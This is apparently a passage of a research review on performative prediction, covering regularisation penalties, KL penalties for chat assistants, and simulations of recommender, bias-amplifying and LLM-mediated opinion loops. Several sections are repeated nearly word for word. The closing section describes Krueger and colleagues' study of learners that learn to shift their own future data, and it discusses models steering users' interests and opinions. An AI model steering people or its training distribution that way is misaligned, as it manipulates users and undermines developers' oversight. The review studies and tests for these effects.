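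In the two-group example, the optimum lies in the other direction, and retraining reaches the optimal forecast of 90% only with a negative penalty, δ = −0.25, which rewards the developer for exaggerating. The examples differ because a higher forecast makes the euro answers more spread out and harder to predict, but makes the yes-or-no groups more one-sided and easier to predict.

This also helps explain a result about people, such as loan applicants, who change their recorded characteristics to get a better decision. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) assume that a more accurate classifier makes the people it turns down harder to identify. They show that minimizing performative risk is then equivalent to training a classifier to withstand an adversary who alters the data. They think this helps explain why penalties have worked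 well in experiments with such applicants. When a model makes its own predictions come true, as in the two-group example, the developer's optimum is a bolder model rather than a more cautious one.

### Anchors and their dates

An *anchor penalty* adds κ(θ − θ_ref)² to the loss, where θ_ref is a fixed reference model. A ridge penalty is the special case in which the reference is zero. In the two-group example, the fixed point is

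- θ = (s + κθ_ref)/(1 + κ − β)

If the developer fitted the reference before deploying anything, θ_ref is 0.2. With κ = 1, retraining then settles at 0.229 instead of 0.267, so the forecast for group A is 72.9%, and 75.7% of the group say yes. If the developer fits the reference after retraining has settled, θ_ref is 0.267 and the fixed point stays at 0.267, where the penalty is zero. A reference fitted to the data from the first deployment gives a fixed point of 0.257.

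Even an infinitely strong anchor leaves part of the shift in place. It fixes the forecast for group A at 70%, but people still hear that forecast, so 75% of them still say yes. An anchor only limits how far the model moves from the reference, and the reference itself may already influence people.

The anchor gradually loses its effect if the developer keeps renewing it. Suppose the developer lets retraining settle, makes the resulting model the new reference, and repeats the process. With κ = 1, the fixed point moves from 0.229 to 0.245, then to 0.254, and eventually to 0.267. Each reference differs little from the last, but the small changes add up to the same drift as with no anchor.

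The date matters much more when opinion can settle in more than one place. In the tanh example, average opinion becomes tanh(2f) after the model reports an estimate f, and without a penalty it ends near −0.96 or 0.96. With an anchor, retraining replaces f with

- (tanh(2f) + κf_ref)/(1 + κ)

Suppose κ is 1.5 and the developer set the anchor at 0, when the population was still evenly divided. Both extreme fixed points disappear and the even split becomes stable, because tanh(2f) is steepest at 0, where its slope is 2, and the penalty divides that slope by 2.5, reducing it to 0.8, which is below 1. A population that had reached 0.96 would return to an even split, although the return would slow near the end.

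If the developer adds the same penalty after opinion has reached 0.96, using the current model as the reference, the fixed point at 0.96 stays but those at 0 and −0.96 disappear. If an outside event moved opinion to −0.96 and the developer retrained on the new data, the model's successive estimates would be 0.19, 0.72 and 0.93, and opinion would rise back toward 0.96. The penalty makes the first consensus permanent, whereas a large enough event could otherwise have replaced it with another.

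An early anchor also has to be accurate. A poll of 100 people from an evenly divided population can easily be off by 0.1. If the developer sets the anchor at 0.1, the model settles at 0.24 and opinion at 0.44. With an anchor of 0.4, measured while a consensus was forming, the model settles at 0.56 and opinion at 0.81.

These calculations assume that opinion depends only on the current model, so people drop a view once the model stops supporting it. If people had come to hold the view independently of the model, opinion would take longer to return to an even split, or might not return at all.

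### Penalizing each update

A *step penalty* adds η(θ − φ)², where φ is the previously deployed version. At a fixed point the new model is the same as the old one, so the penalty is zero and every fixed point stays in place. The penalty changes only how fast retraining converges. In the two-group example, each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by (β + η)/(1 + η) instead of β. With β = 0.25 and η = 1, this factor rises from 0.25 to 0.625, so retraining takes longer to reach the same 76.7%.

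A step penalty can stop oscillation. If β is −1.25, retraining without the penalty overshoots the stable forecast for group A by more each time. With η = 1, each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and the stable forecast by −0.125, so the forecasts go from 50% to 60%, then 58.8%, then 58.9%, which is the stable forecast. At this β, retraining converges for any η above 0.125.

But the step penalty can't stop runaway growth, because when β is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every η. With β = 1.25 and η = 1, the forecasts for group A are 60%, 71%, 84% and 92%, and keep approaching 100%. Without the penalty, they would have reached 100% on the third retraining. In the tanh example, the evenly divided population also stays unstable however heavy the penalty is. The extra rounds may still be useful, because they give the developer more time to notice the growth.

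Step penalties also reduce the effect of sampling error. Kabra and Patel proved that, for a population whose average shifts with the model, retraining on samples of constant size never fully settles, because each new sample moves the model again. If the developer in the two-group example polls 100 people each round, the forecasts keep varying around the stable one by about 4.4 percentage points. With η = 9, the variation falls to about 1.1 points, but each round covers only 7.5% of the remaining distance to the stable forecast, instead of 75%.

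Kabra and Patel show that if the penalty's weight grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the model converges to the stable model, even with samples of constant size. But it also becomes less and less able to follow changes in opinion that it did not cause. Lee and Zrnic's results on outside change suggest that this could be a serious problem.

### Learners that plan several steps ahead

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called a *policy*, to choose actions over time. In each situation (*state*), the policy picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and training looks for the policy with the highest total reward. A recommender trained this way might treat a viewer's interests as part of the state and learn which videos change them. Because it then models part of its own influence, it can steer viewers, and a penalty on the states they end up in is no longer a constant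 in its objective.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that change the rules of their environment, meaning the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. In each round the learner finds the best policy under the current rules and deploys it, and the rules then change in response. The learner accounts for the effects of its actions under the current rules, but not for how deploying its policy will change those rules.

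"Performative Reinforcement Learning" adds a penalty based on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting less. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these frequencies, so it favours spreading visits evenly rather than staying close to how people behaved before the policy. The paper proves that retraining converges to a stable policy if the penalty is heavy enough relative to how strongly the environment responds.

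The required weight can be very large. If there are ten states, rewards count 90% as much with each step of delay, and each rule has a sensitivity of only 0.001, the formula requires a weight of almost 200,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty would almost completely determine the policy. But the proof covers the worst case, and in the paper's simulations of a small grid, a weight of 1 was enough as long as the other agents didn't respond too abruptly.

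An example from Mandal and colleagues shows that such a penalty can also improve the outcome. Suppose a music service plays either a hit or an unfamiliar song. If a fraction θ of its songs are unfamiliar, each unfamiliar song earns a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and each hit earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, because listeners appreciate the hit more after a break. The hit earns more whenever θ is above zero, so retraining ends at θ = 0, where the average reward is 0.5. The best fraction is one quarter, with an average reward of 0.525. If the service subtracts 0.2 times the sum of the squares of the two fractions from the reward it maximises, retraining instead settles at one third, where the average reward before the penalty is 0.522. The penalty helps here because it favours variety, which listeners happen to reward.

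More generally, Mandal and colleagues proved that for some penalty weight, retraining ends at a policy whose reward is close to the highest possible. Their upper bound on the gap between the two rewards shrinks to zero as the environment's response weakens.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods reach only stable policies. Their method also estimates how the environment's rules respond, by trying slightly different policies and comparing the total rewards after the environment has responded. It then moves towards the better policies. They prove that this reaches the optimal policy if the penalty is heavy enough compared with the environment's response, a condition similar to the one earlier work needed for convergence to a stable policy. So a comparable penalty can lead to either a stable or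 an optimal policy, depending on whether the learner takes its influence on the rules into account.

The optimal policy here is the one that maximizes the reward minus the penalty. Chen and Huang penalize predictable choices, so a heavier penalty makes the optimal policy more random.

### The KL penalty used for chat assistants

When developers train a chat assistant on people's ratings, they usually include a penalty that keeps its answers close to those of a reference model, typically the assistant before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the reference to give an answer, averaged over the new model's answers. Chen and Huang's penalty is the same kind of measure, with a reference that chooses completely at random.

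The KL penalty therefore pulls the model toward its reference but doesn't measure the population. Two assistants that start from the same reference and give the same answers incur the same penalty, even if one has a thousand users and the other a billion. The penalty is also the same for an answer that readers ignore and one that changes their minds, if the new model departs equally far from the reference in both cases.

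Suppose the reference answers the question about the city's charge favourably half the time, and raters score favourable answers 0.2 points higher on average. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of a favourable answer by e^(rating gap/κ). If κ is 0.2, the odds rise from 1 to 2.7, so 73% of answers are favourable. If those answers persuade some raters and the gap grows to 0.3, the next assistant answers favourably 82% of the time. The penalty limits how much the ratings change the assistant's answers, but it doesn't correct for the assistant's effect on the ratings.

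This calculation assumes that both assistants have the same reference. If the developer uses the first assistant as the reference for the second, the odds multiply again, and 92% of the answers are favourable. The same kind of shift can happen less visibly if the developer builds a new reference from recent web text, because people who had read the first assistant's answers may have written some of it.

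## Simulations of populations and models that retrain on each other

In the two-group example, everyone in a group responds the same way. Simulations can include people with different tastes and opinions, and some use real language models instead of a formula. The researchers still choose how the simulated people respond, and that choice largely determines where the feedback loop settles.

### Recommenders

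The first simulations of such loops modeled recommender systems. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users of a platform that adds ten new items each round. Users have fixed preferences and pick one item per round, based on how much they expect to like it and how high the platform ranks it. A user will pick the tenth-ranked item over the top one only if it has about six times the appeal. The researchers compared four standard recommenders with a random one and with an ideal one that knows what each user would enjoy. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and ran the simulation for another 50. In the other, they retrained it in each of the last 90 rounds.

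To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had picked by the number that either had picked. After a single training, this overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then fell back. With constant retraining, it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, and users were no happier with their picks. Users who got less enjoyment than under the ideal recommender generally overlapped more with their partner.

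Only behaviour becomes more uniform here, because the users' tastes never change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a single user whose tastes do change. In each of 5,000 steps, the recommender shows five items. The user has a 50% chance of clicking an item if their interest in it is 0, and a 99% chance if it is 5. For about half of the items, clicking raises the user's interest a little and not clicking lowers it, so items the user likes become more attractive and the others less. For the rest, clicking lowers the user's interest and not clicking raises it.

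Jiang and colleagues call the loop degenerate if a user's interests can move arbitrarily far from where they started. All the recommenders except a random one soon narrowed their selection to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly changed them faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, so better predictions made the problem worse. Even random recommendations eventually lead to extreme interests, because under the assumed user response, interest in any self-reinforcing item inevitably becomes extreme if the platform keeps showing it. They therefore suggest continually adding new items, so that the platform can limit how often it shows each one.

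Neither simulation includes creators who change what they make in response to the recommender. According to Dean and colleagues, most recommender simulators leave this out.

### When a loop amplifies a bias

Recommenders learn from what people pick, but a model can also produce training examples. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a loop in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. The developer keeps all old examples and retrains on the growing collection.

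Suppose photos of female hospital staff don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and people have tagged two thirds of them "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely tag will tag every new photo "nurse". If the model tags half of the new photos and people tag the rest, the share of "nurse" tags in the data will rise from 67% towards 83%. If the model instead picks tags at random in the same proportions as the data, the share will stay at 67%.

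Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's output is about as biased as the data it learned from. If the output is never more biased than the data by more than g, they prove that its bias never exceeds the original bias by more than

- g × (m + k)/m

To see why, let b be the excess bias in the data once it has stopped changing. New examples must then have the same excess on average. People's examples have no excess and the model's have b + g, so b = k(b + g)/(m + k), which gives b = gk/m. The model's output has an excess of b + g, which is the limit above. If people label a fifth of the new examples, the limit is five times g.

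Their experiments with real models fit this account. An image classifier trained on skewed labels stayed stable. A model that labels who is doing what in a picture produced output that was considerably more gender-biased than its data from the start, and the bias became much worse. Language models that continued toxic prompts became more toxic and repetitive, but they were far more stable when they sampled each word at random than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Overfitting a model to its data made beam search more stable, because an overfitted model tends to reproduce the mix of labels it saw.

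The same would apply to opinions. If 60% of posts favour the city's charge for drivers and an assistant always gives the most likely answer, all its answers will favour the charge. But people in these experiments never react to the model, and their new labels always follow the original distribution.

### One authority and 100 simulated people

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem describes how a population can lock in a false belief by counting the same evidence repeatedly, also ran a simulation in which the people change and the model doesn't. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model from OpenAI, plays 100 people and an "authority" whom they consult. Each person holds a belief, written out in words, about a claim from a debating forum on Reddit. The four claims are that:

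- public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected
- population decline is good for future generations
- the court ruling *Citizens United* was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- history will see Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not leaving the Supreme Court in time

In each round, the authority reads all 100 statements in its prompt and writes one statement that sums them up. The simulated people believe the authority is an expert, and their instructions tell them how much to trust it, for example "high trust". They read its statement and revise their own. Another model, GPT-4.1, then rates each person's belief from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are opposite stances that a third model found in the Reddit posts.

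Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 on some and near 0.9 on others. On Ginsburg, people started in two camps with an average opinion of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. The researchers report the same pattern across eight runs and for different starting beliefs.

The authority works from a prompt containing only the current beliefs and is never retrained, as if a developer could instantly refit a model to what everyone thinks now. What the model learned in its original training stays fixed, though, and may bias every summary in the same direction.

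Averaging alone can't explain the result on Ginsburg, since people who keep moving towards an average of 0.5 end at 0.5. Qiu and colleagues note that language models favour popular beliefs. If the authority responds to a 55 to 45 majority with a statement that simply takes the majority's side, each round will exaggerate the lean, as in the tanh example. GPT-4.1-Nano could also favour one side of these topics itself, which would affect the authority and all 100 people alike. The final scores don't distinguish between these explanations. If people moved just as far after repeatedly reading one fixed statement, the feedback loop would not be the cause.

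A score near the end of the scale may also overstate how extreme a view is. Some simulated people moved to hedged statements, for example that population decline is beneficial if society manages it well. How often this happened depended on the language model used to simulate them.

The simulation shows homogenization, not lock-in. In lock-in, contrary evidence no longer dislodges the dominant belief, but the simulated people receive no evidence after the first round, only the authority's summaries. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to see simulations in which people also receive new evidence. It would also help to let trust change, since the simulated people can't lose confidence in an authority that starts to contradict them.

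### Training on text for a shrinking group

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) retrains actual language models but represents their users only by a schedule.

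## Simulations of populations and models that retrain on each other

Some simulations use real language models where the two-group example uses a formula. The loop's final state depends largely on how the researchers make the simulated people respond.

### Recommenders

Researchers first simulated such loops for recommenders. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users of a platform that adds ten new items each round. Users have fixed preferences and pick one item per round, based on how much they expect to like it and how high the platform ranks it. The tenth-ranked item needs about six times the appeal of the top item to be picked over it. The paper compares four standard recommenders with a random one and an ideal one that has access to what each user would enjoy. One version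 of the simulation trains each recommender once, after 50 rounds, then runs for another 50. The other retrains it in each of the last 90 rounds.

They measured homogenization by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. After a single training, this overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then fell back. With constant retraining, it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without making users any happier with their picks. Users who enjoyed their picks less than under the ideal recommender generally had more overlap with their partner.

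The users' tastes never change here, so only their behaviour becomes more uniform. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets tastes change but simulates a single user. In each of 5,000 steps, the recommender shows five items. The chance of a click is 50% if the user's interest in an item is 0, and 99% if it is 5. For about half of the items, a click raises the user's interest a little and a missed click lowers it, so items the user likes become more attractive and the others less. For the rest, a click has the opposite effect.

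Jiang and colleagues call the loop degenerate if interests can move arbitrarily far from where they started. In their simulations, every recommender except a random one soon showed only the five items with the strongest reinforcement. A recommender given the user's exact interests changed them faster than two that had to estimate them from clicks. Under the assumed user response, even random recommendations eventually lead to extreme interests, because interest in any self-reinforcing item becomes extreme if the platform keeps showing it. The researchers therefore suggest continually adding new items so that the platform can limit how often it shows each one.

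Neither simulation includes creators who change what they make in response to the recommender. According to Dean and colleagues, most recommender simulators leave this out.

### When a loop amplifies a bias

Recommenders learn from what people pick, but a model can also produce training examples itself. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a loop in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. The developer keeps all old examples and retrains on the whole collection.

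Suppose photos of female hospital staff don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and people have tagged two thirds of them "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely tag will tag every new photo "nurse". If the model tags half of the new photos and people tag the rest as before, the share of "nurse" in the data will rise from 67% towards 83%. A model that picks tags at random, in the same proportions as the data, would leave the share at 67%.

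Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's output is about as biased as the data it learned from. If the two never differ by more than g, they prove that the output's bias never differs from the original bias by more than

- g × (m + k)/m

To see why, suppose the model's output is always more biased than its data by g, and let b be the excess bias in the data once it has stopped changing. New examples must then also have an average excess of b. The m examples that people label have no excess and the k that the model labels have an excess of b + g, so b = k(b + g)/(m + k). This gives b = gk/m, so the output's excess is b + g = g(m + k)/m, which is the limit above. If people label a fifth of the new examples, the limit is five times g.

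Their experiments with real models fit this account. An image classifier trained on skewed labels stayed stable. A model that labels who is doing what in a picture became significantly more gender-biased, and its output had poorly matched its training data from the start. Language models that continued toxic prompts became more toxic and repetitive, but they were much more stable when they sampled words at random than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Training a model until it overfitted made beam search more stable, because such a model tends to reproduce the mix of examples in its training data.

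The same would apply to opinions. If 60% of posts favour the city's charge for drivers and an assistant always gives the most likely answer, all of its answers will favour the charge. But the people in this loop never react to the model, and their new labels always follow the original distribution.

### One authority and 100 simulated people

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem describes how a population can lock in a false belief by counting the same evidence repeatedly, also ran a simulation in which the people change and the model doesn't. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model from OpenAI, plays 100 people and an "authority" whom they consult. Each person holds a belief, written out in words, about a claim from a debating forum on Reddit. The four claims are that:

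- public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected
- population decline is good for future generations
- the court ruling *Citizens United* was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- history will see Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not leaving the Supreme Court in time

In each round, the authority reads all 100 statements in its prompt and writes one statement summarizing them. The simulated people regard the authority as an expert, and their instructions set how much they trust it, for example "high trust". They read its statement and revise their own. Another model, GPT-4.1, then rates each person's belief from 0 to 1, where the ends of the scale are two opposite stances that a third model found in the Reddit posts.

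Opinions converged on all four topics, each time near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, people started in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. The researchers report the same pattern across eight runs and different starting beliefs.

The simulation puts the current beliefs in the authority's prompt instead of retraining it, which is like instantly refitting a model to what everyone thinks now. But what the model learned in its original training stays fixed, and may bias every summary in the same direction.

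Averaging alone can't explain the result on Ginsburg, since people who keep moving towards an average of 0.5 end at 0.5. Qiu and colleagues note that language models favour popular beliefs. If the authority responds to a 55 to 45 majority by simply taking the majority's side, each round will exaggerate the lean, as in the tanh example. GPT-4.1-Nano could also have its own leaning on these topics, which would affect the authority and all 100 people alike. Both explanations are consistent with the final scores. If people moved just as far after repeatedly reading one fixed statement, the feedback loop would not be the cause.

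A score near the end of the scale may also overstate how extreme a simulated person's view is, because some of the simulated people moved to hedged statements, such as that population decline is beneficial if society manages it well. How often they hedged depended on which language model played them.

The simulation shows homogenization rather than lock-in, because the people in it receive only the authority's summaries, never outside evidence that could overturn the consensus. Qiu and colleagues would like to see simulations in which people receive new evidence as well. Letting trust change would also help, since people in this simulation can't lose confidence in an authority that contradicts them.

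### Training on text for a shrinking group

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, retrained language models but used a fixed schedule in place of real users. The schedule represents two groups of users, one of which the model serves better. The other group gradually stops using the model, so a smaller share of the prompts comes from it. In each round, the current model answers a new set of prompts, and the next model trains on those answers.

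The researchers compared full retraining, in which each new model starts from the same base model, with incremental fine-tuning, in which it starts from the previous round's model.

They also measured two kinds of bias. *Preference bias* is how far the output leans towards the favoured group. *Disparate bias* is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

In the main test of preference bias, models continued news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The right was the favoured group, and the left's share of the prompts fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. (One passage in the paper swaps the initial article counts for the two sides, but the other settings imply that the right had the majority.) A classifier then judged the continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side, so about 50% of an unbiased model's continuations should be judged right-leaning. The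 table gives this percentage for Llama3.1-8B. In the last two rows, the models trained on real articles with the same falling share from the left.

| Training text | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Incremental | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Model's own | Full retraining | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Real articles | Incremental | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
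| Real articles | Full retraining | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The score rose by only 4 to 5 points with real articles. Training on the model's own text added another 12 points under incremental fine-tuning and 4 under full retraining. Full retraining may limit the increase somewhat because it starts from the same base model each time, whereas incremental fine-tuning carries forward the lean from every earlier round.

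The departure of left-leaning users may not matter much. With another model, Llama2-7B, the score rose from 58% to 74.0% when their share fell, and to 74.6% when it stayed at 40%. When their share started at 20%, the decline made a difference of only 1.5 points, about as large as the sampling error for 1,000 articles. Most of the growth in bias therefore seems to come from the models training on their own text. The departures also follow the schedule whatever the model does, so the simulation leaves out any effect a better model might have on keeping left-leaning users.

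In a second test, the favoured group wanted factual writing and the other group wanted creative writing. Preference bias rose again, but the researchers had stretched the scale because the raw scores all fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

Wang and colleagues measured disparate bias as the gap in a model's accuracy between easy maths problems, taken from Chinese school exams, and hard ones, taken from olympiads. Over five rounds, as the share of hard problems fell from 40% to 20%, the gap shrank, but overall accuracy also fell. For example, if a hypothetical model goes from solving 80% of easy and 40% of hard problems to solving 60% and 30%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30 even though accuracy falls on both groups.

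To reduce preference bias, Wang and colleagues tried *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several answers and the developer trains only on the better ones. They scored each answer for fluency and similarity to the article's real continuation, giving similarity most of the weight. They also generated more answers for prompts from the disadvantaged group and kept more of them. This worked better on the news task than three simpler ways of selecting answers or keeping all old data, but keeping old data worked best on creative writing.

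The remedy reintroduces human text, because the score requires a real continuation for comparison. A developer who trains on users' new questions doesn't have such a continuation.

The result also depends on the training method. In a smaller news experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and chose the pairs by fluency alone. The share of right-leaning continuations fell over three rounds, from 63% to between 61% and 62%. Under ordinary fine-tuning with the incremental method, the score still rose from 62% to 72% when the researchers replaced half of the model's own text with another model's.

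### Models with political audiences

In all of these simulations, everyone uses the same system. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) asked in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* what happens if people choose between several models and each model learns from its own users' feedback. They start from an experiment with 1,884 Americans that they report elsewhere. In that experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers.

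Törnberg and colleagues tested whether such audiences could change a model by training pairs of identical language models with DPO on feedback from simulated users. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. The users' preferences came from national surveys. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The Qwen2.5-1.5B copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions, the GPT-OSS-20B copies to 21% and the Mistral-7B copies to 12%. In all five runs for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies differed almost as often on topics the researchers had left out of training.

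These figures show that an audience can shape a model, but they probably overstate how much. With lighter training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. The simulated users also agree with their party too consistently, because each one always prefers the available answer with the most support in the party. If 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B, a real audience that is 90% Democratic would favour A 57% of the time, but the simulated audience would favour it 90% of the time.

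Mixing the audiences' feedback made the models diverge less. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the copies differed on 32% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, on 17% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and on 4% when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once.

The last part simulates 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Each user has a fixed political position between −1 and 1, and each model starts close to 0. Users tend to choose a model near their own position. Each model then moves 5% of the way towards the average position of its users and 1% of the way back towards 0.

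The models moved apart, and small initial differences largely determined whether each went left or right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, the effect almost disappeared. A stronger pull towards 0 also weakened it. The effect was stronger when users tended to stay with the same model.

Whether the models separate depends on how much users care about political distance. Let a be the weight they give it, so that a model 0.1 closer to a user has e^(0.1a) times the odds of being chosen. At a = 4, that is about 1.5. A rough calculation for small differences between the models gives

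- average position of a model's users ≈ 0.41 × a × the model's distance from the average model

where 0.41 is how far a typical user is from the centre. If a is 4, a model 0.1 to the right of the others attracts users who are on average 0.16 to the right, and they pull it further out. If a is 2, its users are only 0.08 to the right, so they pull it back. Including the pull towards 0, the models separate when a is above about 2.9.

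Törnberg and colleagues' estimates of *a* from the human experiment range from 1 to 4, depending on the task and on how different the models seemed to people. Their main simulation uses 4, which they acknowledge is near the upper end. They also acknowledge that the human results are compatible with models either moving apart or staying together. With the weaker learning they measured under lighter training, *a* would have to be about 3.8 for models to move apart. They haven't tested whether people would notice the political differences that such training creates and choose models based on them.

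### Why the end states differ

Some simulations end in a single consensus, others in extreme interests, and others in models that diverge. The results differ mostly because the simulations make different assumptions about who receives which information and what can change.

| Simulation | Models | Answers | What users can change | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | One | Mostly personal | What they pick | More similar picks, same tastes |
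| Jiang and colleagues | One, with one user | Personal | Their interests | Extreme interests |
| Qiu and colleagues | One | The same for everyone | Their opinions, but not their trust | One consensus per topic, near 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | One | Depend on the prompt | Nothing (some leave on a schedule) | Output leans towards the larger group |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Four | The same for all users of a model | Which model they use, but not their opinions | Models move apart |

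The outcome depends on these assumptions. Suppose half of a population is at 0.2 on an opinion scale and half at 0.8, and in each round people move halfway towards the answer they hear. If one model tells everyone the population's average, they all end at 0.5. If the model exaggerates any lean away from 0.5, a slight majority on one side can move everyone to that end of the scale. This may be what happens in Qiu and colleagues' simulation, where the two extremes occur on different topics and never within one population.

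If the model instead tells people the average of their own side, the groups stay at 0.2 and 0.8. Two separate models that each learn from one side have the same effect, so one model is enough to keep the groups divided. Törnberg and colleagues found some evidence that one model can answer each side differently. They trained models on feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions, though Qwen hardly did.

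How much people trust a model can matter as much as its answers. If people ignore any answer more than 0.25 away from their own view, an answer of 0.5, the average, changes nobody's view, because it is 0.3 away from both groups. People in Qiu and colleagues' simulation can't ignore answers this way, because their instructions fix how much they trust the model. In Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, users can leave a model they disagree with, and this makes the models diverge.

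Fixed opinions also limit how far the models can separate. With the main simulation's settings, a model settles at five sixths of its users' average position, so it is always more moderate than its audience. If the models could also persuade people, each audience might become more uniform while the gap between audiences grew.

### Language models in place of people

Language models can express beliefs in words and respond to arguments, unlike the users in the other simulations. But 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano vary much less than 100 people, because they share the same training and differ only through their instructions, starting beliefs and chance. Repeating the simulation eight times shows that the result is reliable for this model, but doesn't show that people would behave the same way. The amount of hedging changed with the language model, so at least part of the result depends on which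 model stands in for people.

Trust is an even bigger problem, because it determines how strongly the simulated people respond. An agent told to trust the authority highly will probably defer to it, which tests how well the model follows instructions. Real people may trust a chat assistant on tax rules but not on abortion, and may trust it less after a mistake.

Qiu and colleagues' simulation is more informative about the authority, because it uses a language model to represent a language model. It suggests that a model that repeatedly summarizes the views of a divided population may not preserve the division. Törnberg and colleagues use language models only to represent language models. They measure how real models change in response to feedback, and represent the users with a simple formula based partly on the human experiment.

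Researchers could test the simulated agents by showing the authority's statements to people with the same starting beliefs and comparing how far each group's beliefs move. Agreement after one round would not be enough, because small errors can add up over 200 rounds. If people moved only slightly less than the agents each time, or drifted back between rounds, they might never reach a consensus.

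## Simulated tests of penalties and of incentives to shift the population

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a learner for shifting the population, so a penalty on distribution shift matters only if something else does. Researchers have used simulations to test when learners start to exploit their influence over the population, and whether a penalty can stop them without too much loss of performance.

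### How a short-sighted learner becomes far-sighted

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether a learner trained only on its present score would still learn to change its future data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would act on it after enough training.

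Researchers built two simple "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but removes the other number's whole variance from the error in the next. A learner fails the test if it makes this trade.

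The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per round, while one that always defects scores −0.5. A short-sighted learner should defect, because defecting always gives the higher score in the current round. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means giving up present reward to change the future environment.

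Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The scoring rule and the learners' own training stayed the same, but large populations of learners often failed, especially when the outer loop selected frequently.

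One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after several rounds, when earlier cooperation has already raised their scores. But learners failed even when the outer loop selected among them after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current score includes the benefit.

An example adapted from the paper shows how this protects cooperation. Suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 0.5 at first, because it still benefits from having cooperated in the previous round. The outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the new defector scores 0.5 but the original scores −0.5, so the outer loop copies the new defector over the original, leaving two defectors. From then on both defectors score −0.5 while the other three learners score 0, and the outer loop replaces the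 defectors with cooperators.

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which here estimates the value of each action from its average past reward. The learner mostly repeats its last action, so it usually cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time, but this happened only from a particular starting point. With an ordinary start, it always defected.

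The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment after every round, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

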